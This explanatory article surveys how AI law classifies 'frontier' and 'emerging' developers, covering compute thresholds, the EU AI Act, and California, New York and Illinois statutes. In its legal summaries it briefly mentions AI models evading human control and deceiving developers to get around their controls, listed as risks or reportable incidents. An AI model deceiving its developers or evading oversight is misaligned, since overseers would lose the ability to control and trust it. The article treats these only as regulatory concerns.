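# Frontier, emerging and other broad classes of AI developers and countries in AI governance

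## What it means to call an AI developer "frontier" or "emerging"

AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and company policies that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Legislators, ministries and research groups sort AI developers (the organisations that train AI models) into a few broad classes and treat each class differently. The best-known class is "frontier", which refers to the most advanced AI models or the companies that build them. "Emerging" is a looser term for newer companies and for countries still building an AI industry.

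A class has a practical effect in governance when it has a criterion, a threshold and a consequence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, explains this with an example from banking. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a US bank with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets counts as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve then watches it more closely. Assets are the criterion, $250 billion is the threshold, and the extra scrutiny is the consequence.

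Some classes limit access rather than impose duties. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" to keep machines above a set speed from rival states. The threshold began at 195 million theoretical operations per second, but chips improved so fast that officials had to change it six times within a decade, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary. Other classes create only expectations. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test their models for severe risks and limit those risks. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

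### Foundation models, training compute and FLOP

Almost every definition of "frontier" starts from the foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. This category includes large language models but not models that only generate music.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

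Laws set compute thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, about the right order of magnitude for the chips in AI data centres, would need roughly 3,200 years to reach 10^26. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would need about 58 days, and would reach 10^25 in under six. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed. Nobody crosses 10^26 by accident or on a small budget. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, which compares the legal definitions under discussion at the time, puts the cost of such a run at more than $100 million at 2024 prices.

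### Where "frontier" came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) did much to popularize the word "frontier" in AI policy. The paper, published in July 2023, had 24 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

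The definition uses "could" because the safety rules were meant to apply during development, before anyone had tested the finished model, so membership could not depend on the test. The paper also said that the models then in use did not yet seem to have such capabilities. "Frontier" therefore entered the debate as a class for the next generation of models, and no model was certain to belong to it.

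The 2023 definition of frontier AI also deliberately excludes some dangerous systems. Researchers once used a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it found over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. That system is not frontier AI under the definition because it is narrow. The paper suggests that more targeted rules suit such cases better, because developers who build a narrow system to find toxic molecules know its purpose, so they are easier to hold liable.

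Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could use a very large amount of training compute as an initial filter for identifying frontier models before they are developed. They mentioned 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had used up to then. They found none of their options fully satisfying, and they called frontier AI "a dynamic category". A model might leave the category as society's defences improve, while better algorithms would let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

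Some of the authors preferred to call development "frontier" when it aims at novel and broad capabilities, for instance when a model uses more training compute than any model already deployed. The rules could then cover a model without anyone first judging how dangerous it is. Under this definition there would always be some frontier models, whereas a definition based on danger might cover none.

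### What the word means now

Current usage mostly follows the dissenters. Sexton defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time, and Bommasani and colleagues define them as the most capable foundation models. Both cite danger as the reason to care about these models, but it is no longer part of the definition.

Bommasani and colleagues also gave eight examples for March 2025, and Sexton listed seven models for May 2026. Six companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba and Tencent are only on the earlier list, and the French company Mistral is only on the later one. Neither list includes a score or a cut-off, so a reader cannot tell whether Alibaba fell behind or Sexton used a stricter standard.

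Lawmakers need a criterion that companies can check against their own records, and they have mostly chosen a threshold for training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, used 10^26 FLOP as an interim threshold for what it called dual-use foundation models. Three US state laws now use 10^26 for "frontier model", and the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. As more models pass a fixed threshold, it stops singling out the most advanced ones. Sexton, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025 and only a handful had passed 10^26, but that projections for 2030 put 239 models above 10^26. A threshold can also miss leading models, because, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, good data and new algorithms can produce one without record compute.

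"Frontier" also describes companies. The UK government addressed "frontier AI organisations" when it prepared its 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the Seoul commitments a year later applied to firms rather than models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise uses "frontier AI developers" for companies that publish safety frameworks. Counts of these companies vary. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten in the United States, because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve worldwide, because twelve had published a framework. By this second standard, a company counts as frontier because of the commitments it has made, whether or not its models are among the leading ones. METR's count of published policies includes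 Magic, Naver and G42, none of which is on either list of leading models.

Using these terms loosely does little harm in conversation but can do a lot in law. Courts in many jurisdictions read a legal term by its ordinary meaning, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, and even experts often use "frontier AI" and "foundation model" interchangeably. A statute that left "frontier" undefined would lead some companies to follow rules not meant for them and others to break rules they didn't know applied to them.

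### Four ways to define the class

Bommasani and colleagues describe four kinds of properties that legislators could use to set thresholds for AI developers, each with a precedent from another field.

| Property of the... | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere | When the figure is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury records | At any time |
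| Cost | Compute cost of training the model | US plants need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU platforms with 45 million monthly users face stricter rules | After release |

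They advise starting with the purpose of the rule. A legislator who wants to shield young startups can exempt firms by head count or revenue. One who worries about misuse should look at what the model can do, and one who worries about large-scale disruption should look at how many people and businesses depend on it.

The figures most directly related to harm become available last, and a rule about handling training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that it applies. Some figures are also hard to measure in an agreed way, and someone outside the company has to be able to check them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and as a result many concluded they had nothing to report.

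They advise against ordinary measures of company size, since Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by head count while a huge firm in another industry that only experiments with AI looks large. They would use compute only as an easy first filter. They see evaluations of risk and observed impact as promising but not yet practical. Compute's appeal and its weakness have the same source, since, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

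Criteria can also be combined, and whether a model must meet one or all of them matters as much as the thresholds. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is an example. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP *or* enough compute to expect performance like that of such a model in 2024. The second criterion would have kept covering efficient newcomers as algorithms improved. After pushback from people who feared for innovation, the final version covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP *and* cost over $100 million. As compute got cheaper, the cost requirement would have excluded models that exceeded the compute threshold. The two versions covered much the same models at the time of the vote, but would have covered very different ones ten years later.

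### "Emerging" has no such definition

In official and legal writing, "emerging" usually describes things such as practices or requirements rather than developers. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) covers safety processes, many of them already in use at leading companies. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson's *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks* covers what companies put in such frameworks, and Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* covers new legal duties. The laws that define a frontier developer have no matching name for developers below the threshold.

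The press and investors have their own word for new entrants, "neolab", and those who define it use different criteria. In January 2026, Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* described neolabs as startups that put long-term research and new models ahead of immediate profit, and said there were dozens of them. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* defines them as startups whose founders left major AI companies. Flapping Airplanes, a lab that raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, fits Mint's definition but not The Decoder's, because Ben Spector, who leads it, came from a PhD at Stanford. The lab also fits the definition in *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by the investor Radical Ventures, which accepts founders from leading academic institutions too.

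Counts of neolabs differ accordingly. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. The venture firm Leonis Capital counts 119 since 2024, with $94.3 billion raised, as the Chinese outlet 新浪科技 (Sina Tech) reported in *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Leonis includes companies working on robotics and AI for science as well as general models, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, a fourfold difference shows that the category has no clear boundary. No statute attaches legal consequences to being a neolab, so nobody has had to define the term precisely.

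None of these definitions measures how good a lab's models are. For firms behind the leaders, the natural criterion would be distance from the frontier, and FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* comes closest to using it. The forecasting firm estimates when each of six new labs might reach the frontier, and puts three of them in the mid to late 2030s. As of October 2026, FutureSearch places Thinking Machines Lab far from the frontier, with its best models scoring 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results. Safe Superintelligence, which investors have valued at $32 billion, has released no model to score. These estimates rank the labs by date, but nobody has yet said how many points or months behind a developer must be to count as emerging, or when it stops being emerging.

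For countries, "emerging" tends to mean that a state is still building computing capacity, skills and institutions. Published indices score states on these and sort them into tiers, but each index uses its own criteria.

### What people disagree about

The US Congress is debating where to draw the line. In July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, whose duties grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic's framework would cover only firms that train very large models and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Sexton would rather define the class by capabilities and let officials adjust the definition. Each proposal exempts some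 developers that another would regulate, and people who fear stifling startups disagree with people who fear a cheap, dangerous model about how serious those exemptions are.

Putting developers in one class also encourages people to treat them as interchangeable, which they may not be. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades on safety to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral and the highest grade to Anthropic, though all four are on Sexton's list of frontier labs. If safety grades vary that much within the class, the label "frontier developer" indicates a good deal about what a company can build but little about how carefully it builds it.

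Calling a developer "frontier" may change its behaviour less than people who use the label hope. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six organisations, including Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu AI, that accepted the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework when METR compiled the page. Twelve companies did publish one, but some of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had begun before Seoul, so signing the commitments cannot be what prompted them.

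## The classes now written into law and what each one requires

Four statutes impose duties on developers of leading AI models. The EU AI Act classifies models and has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 classify developers, using a threshold of 10^26 operations and then dividing those above it into two tiers by revenue.

Four invented companies illustrate the effects of these choices. Developer A trained its best model with 3×10^26 operations and earns $20 billion a year. B used 2×10^26 and earns $80 million. C used 4×10^25 and earns $2 billion. D used 5×10^24 and earns $30 million, but it trained its model on the outputs of A's model. This technique, called distillation, can pass on much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Each company offers its model in the EU and in all three states, and none controls another.

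### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some duties on every provider of a "general-purpose AI model", which is roughly what the US state laws call a foundation model. Under Article 53, the provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that suggest 10^23 FLOP as a rough minimum for this class, so all four developers have these duties. If D released its model under a free and open-source licence, it would need only the copyright policy and the data summary.

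Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises as models improve. It is also hard to apply to a model still in training, so Article 51 adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The EU therefore treats compute as evidence that a model belongs to the class, whereas the three states define the class by compute.

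A provider can therefore contest the evidence. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25, or of learning that it will. With the notice, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. C might submit benchmark scores showing that its model trails A's by a wide margin. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI labs, calls a successful outcome a "waiver".

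The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the factors it should weigh, including benchmark results and the model's size and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. D's model could enter the class this way if it inherited enough of A's abilities or became popular enough with businesses.

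D's own compute figure may be too low, because Recital 111 of the Act counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. D might have to add the operations A's model performed to produce the outputs. If that model uses 10^12 operations per token (a word or part of a word), five trillion tokens would push D over 10^25.

Under Article 51, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The threshold was still 10^25 in January 2026, when Kodama and Chen published their guide.

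Companies that modify someone else's model become providers only if the change is large. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines count the modifier as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For A's model, a third is 10^26 FLOP, so C would fall well short even if it used its entire 4×10^25 FLOP to train that model further. D is a provider however little compute it used, because it trained a new model rather than altering A's.

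Article 55 sets out the duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It also has to report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply, explains what this involves. As Kodama and Chen summarise it, signatories must manage four kinds of risk:

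- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

They must bring in independent outside evaluators for a new model unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Evaluators should have at least 20 business days to examine the model before release, though this is a recommendation. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

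OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it complies, and it can expect more requests for information.

The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A's cap would be about $600 million.

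### Who counts as a frontier developer in the three US states

California's law came first, and the other two states copied most of its wording. The law, reproduced in the AI-law archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) that the developer adds later towards the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. A model that took 7×10^25 operations to train and another 4×10^25 to fine-tune is therefore a frontier model. Unlike the AI Act, the state laws do not mention compute spent on synthetic data.

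A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much compute. A company enters the class when the training run begins, before anyone knows what the model can do. A company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer, even if its later models are small.

The state laws are less clear than EU law about companies that modify other developers' models. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power "the person has used", which suggests that a startup fine-tuning a model does not have to count the compute the original developer used. Illinois dropped those words when it shortened the definition, so the question is somewhat more open there. New York's class excludes companies that only host a model, use it or build applications on it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's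 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue from any source in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A frontier developer with no revenue is therefore large if an oil company with revenue above that level controls it, but a minority investor's revenue doesn't count.

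### What California requires at each level

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. None of these items concerns the model's dangers, and most companies already publish them in their product documentation.

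The duty to report accidents is more demanding. A frontier developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
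- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If thieves copied A's weights and nobody was hurt, A would have to report it within five days under the EU Code, but California's law would not require a report.

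Frontier developers of any size also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. They may not retaliate against an employee for reporting a serious danger if that employee is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 refers to foundation models in general, not only frontier models, so an employee of B could report a danger from one of B's smaller models and still be protected.

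Large frontier developers must do all this and also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety framework. It has to cover ten topics, among them how the company:

- decides that a capability is dangerous
- uses outside assessors
- secures unreleased weights
- handles risks from its own internal use of a model

The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use. It must also give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

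The law requires a large developer to write its own framework, and the developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to comply with it. Because the law does not prescribe how safe a model must be, a developer can reduce its exposure to these fines by committing to less in its framework.

Only large frontier developers can receive that fine, and the same is true in New York and Illinois. B must file incident reports in all three states, but the penalty sections do not apply to B if it fails to file them. In California, B's employees could still sue over retaliation.

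### Where New York and Illinois differ

The New York text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 bill that replaced the original act. Illinois's is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both use the same thresholds as California and nearly the same two lists of duties, and both keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The main differences are these:

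| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State filing by large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
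| Maximum fine (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the report by prolonging its investigation.

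New York and Illinois require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's contacts and, if the company is private, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Companies that file share the cost of running the law, and a company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and these will be the first official lists of large frontier developers.

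New York put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can consider further reporting requirements through regulation, so developers' duties may grow without a new law. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

Illinois added an annual audit, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies as the main difference from the other two laws. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it follows the act's transparency rules and its own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor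 sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the disclosure and whistleblower rules start in 2027 but the framework duty starts a year later. The act gives no later date for the risk summaries in transparency reports, so during 2027 A would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires A to have one.

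Illinois's drafters followed New York's act closely and copied a mistake from it. Both acts penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but they define "large frontier developer" and not "large frontier model".

### How the thresholds moved

The state thresholds came out of bargaining. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. Yet the bill he signed on 29 September 2025 also has a 10^26 threshold, and it puts its main duties on companies with high revenue. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

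*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions that narrowed the bill before it became law. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, all in response to the bill's opponents. Anthropic supported the bill, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

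The lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance if the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check this. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations, so California's threshold will be harder to change than the EU's.

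New York began with different definitions. According to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill that legislators passed in 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It defined a "large developer" as a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The bill also counted models distilled from a frontier model. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders had agreed to replace its thresholds. For a while, companies were preparing to follow the agreed version before it became law, and the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained that version.

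The 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act widened the law by removing the cost floor, so a training run of 10^26 operations will still count when falling prices bring its cost below $100 million. They also narrowed it by excluding distilled models. For the upper tier, they replaced the test of spending on compute with California's revenue test. This reduces the number of developers with the full set of duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments also made the maximum fines ten times smaller. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, where the original bill allowed $10 million, and the limit for repeat violations is $3 million instead of $30 million.

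B gained most from the change. Its training run would have cost more than $200 million at 2024 prices, well above the old threshold for a large developer, so it would have had to meet all of New York's duties and risked fines of up to $30 million. Under the amended act, it is an ordinary frontier developer and cannot be fined under the penalty section.

Although the distillation clause seems to describe D exactly, D gained less than one might expect because the original bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million. At the same prices, D's run would have cost roughly $5 million. The clause would have mattered more for A, because it would have covered the smaller, cheaper models that A distils from its own best one.

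Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, includes the audits that California had dropped, with an earlier start date than California had planned, but leaves the thresholds unchanged. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in these states as well as the rest of the country.

### The four developers under the four laws

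The three states use the same thresholds, so each developer falls into the same class in all of them. The table shows the rules once every provision is in effect.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California, New York, Illinois | Duties in the EU | Duties in the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3×10^26, $20 billion) | Model with systemic risk | Large frontier developer | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity, plus the basic duties | Framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use, incident reports; filing in New York and Illinois; audit in Illinois |
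| B (2×10^26, $80 million) | Model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Same as A | Short transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements about risk; whistleblower rules in California and Illinois |
| C (4×10^25, $2 billion) | Model with systemic risk, unless C rebuts the presumption | None | Same as A, unless it rebuts the presumption | None |
| D (5×10^24, distilled, $30 million) | General-purpose model, unless it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it | None | Documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, data summary | None |

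The EU groups A, B and C together, although A earns 250 times as much as B. C has no duties under any of the state laws, despite earning 25 times as much as B. D is outside the upper class everywhere, but only the EU lets an official move it in without new legislation.

B and C could change class quickly. If a company with $1 billion in revenue bought control of B, B would become a large frontier developer without training anything new, because the revenue test includes affiliates. C already meets the revenue test, so it would go from having no duties in California to having the full set on the day it began a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations.

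## The case for drawing the line by training compute

The EU and the three states all start from training compute, although computation is not harmful in itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this choice. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same case in a law journal. Both build on Anderljung and colleagues (2023), who suggested compute as an initial filter. The three works are not independent, since Heim co-wrote the first two and Anderljung worked at the same Oxford research centre as Heim and Koessler.

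Supporters of a training compute threshold claim that compute generally rises with a model's capabilities, that developers can calculate it in advance and outsiders can check the figure, and that very large training runs cost so much that the threshold would not cover small developers.

### From compute to capability

The argument rests on scaling laws, which are equations that relate the size of a training run to the errors the model makes. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its *loss* is a number for how badly it predicts. When developers use more compute, and enlarge the model and its training data to match, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Take an invented law:

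loss = 2.00 × (compute ÷ 10^24)^(−0.05)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 10^25 | 1.78 | 16.8% |
| 10^26 | 1.59 | 20.4% |
| 10^27 | 1.42 | 24.3% |

Each row takes ten times as much compute as the one above it and has a loss about 11% lower. Adding 10^25 operations to a run of 10^25 doubles it and cuts the loss by 3.4%, while adding the same amount to a run of 10^26 cuts the loss by only 0.5%. The percentage cut in loss depends only on the multiple by which compute grows, so it makes sense to set legal thresholds in powers of ten.

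Scaling laws can be very accurate. OpenAI fitted one to its smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the prediction was very close.

Lower loss usually brings better skills, but not always predictably. Models with lower loss tend to score higher on tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Particular skills can appear abruptly, though. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic right, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2×10^22 FLOP of training compute.

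Some researchers think the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow come from how tests are scored. Suppose a sum takes ten steps and only a fully correct answer counts. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve 0.6% of the sums. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%, so steady improvement in the underlying skill produces a sudden rise in the score. Anderljung and colleagues answer that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. Passengers want to know how often a self-driving car crashes, and a nearly correct answer to a maths problem is still wrong. Either way, a developer can forecast that a bigger model will be better overall but can't reliably forecast which new skills it will have, which is a reason to examine every model above a certain size.

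In the chain from training compute to risk, the link from capability to risk is the weakest. A more capable model is more help to someone attacking a computer network, and more people come to rely on it, so its failures do more damage. But a more accurate model also fails less often, and Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. Risk also depends on how many attackers there are and how well society can defend itself. Because every link is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

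### Counting compute and paying for it

A developer can calculate training compute from its plans before training starts, so rules can apply during the run, for example to protect the unfinished model from theft. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

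An outsider can make the same count from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, and they could confirm the total without seeing the model's design or its data.

Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without losing its other abilities. But if the company uses the same algorithms with less compute to stay under a threshold, it gets a weaker model.

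There is still no agreed standard for counting training compute, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. Heim and Koessler are not very worried, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year, which makes small differences in method matter little. This is reasonable for the leading companies but not much help to a developer at 9×10^24 operations, since the choice of method could determine whether it crosses a 10^25 threshold.

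Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. They assume a developer can rent an Nvidia H100 chip for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and they leave out the costs of staff and earlier experiments, so the full cost is much higher. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, which used an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP, cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. Academics and most startups can't spend that much, so a threshold at either level exempts them without a separate rule for small developers.

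The exemption will weaken over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 in 2031 would cost about what a run of 10^25 cost in 2024.

### A filter for deciding whom to examine

Defenders of compute thresholds want little to depend on them because training compute is a crude proxy. Heim and Koessler propose that cruder measures should carry lighter and more provisional duties. Under their proposal, the government would learn about any model that crosses a compute threshold, and the company would have to investigate the model's risks. The results would determine which safeguards the company needs. Heim and Koessler compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's approach to pollution, where a concentration above a set level leads to a fuller assessment.

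Many rules would not depend on compute. AI systems of any size can discriminate in hiring, so rules against this should apply to the use. Copyright rules should cover every general-purpose model. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe compute as the common initial metric for choosing which models to examine, but their own recommendations concern dangerous capabilities and harms.

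Security is a partial exception. Heim and Koessler accept that a company may have to protect a model's weights as soon as the model crosses the threshold, because someone may steal them before testing is finished. They would let the company relax the protection if the model proved harmless.

By this standard, President Biden's executive order used compute well, since it mainly asked companies to notify the government and share test results. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring companies to reduce risks, but it lets a provider argue that its model does not belong in the class. The three state laws do not allow this, so a large developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must write and follow a safety framework even if the model is harmless.

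### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

In April 2023, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that developers should report training runs of 10^27 operations. Others that year, including his colleague Jeff Alstott, preferred 10^26. According to Pistillo and colleagues, such proposals aimed to set the threshold above every model then in use. GPT-4's training was estimated at 2.1×10^25 operations, about a fifth of 10^26. President Biden's executive order used 10^26 that October, and California's SB 1047 did the same in February 2024.

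An EU draft from November 2023 may have set the threshold above 10^26, as Pistillo and colleagues infer from press reports. The version agreed in December set it at 10^25, low enough to cover GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. In Heim and Koessler's terms, the EU chose to regulate models at the frontier of the time, while the United States chose to regulate models beyond it. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a training run above 10^26.

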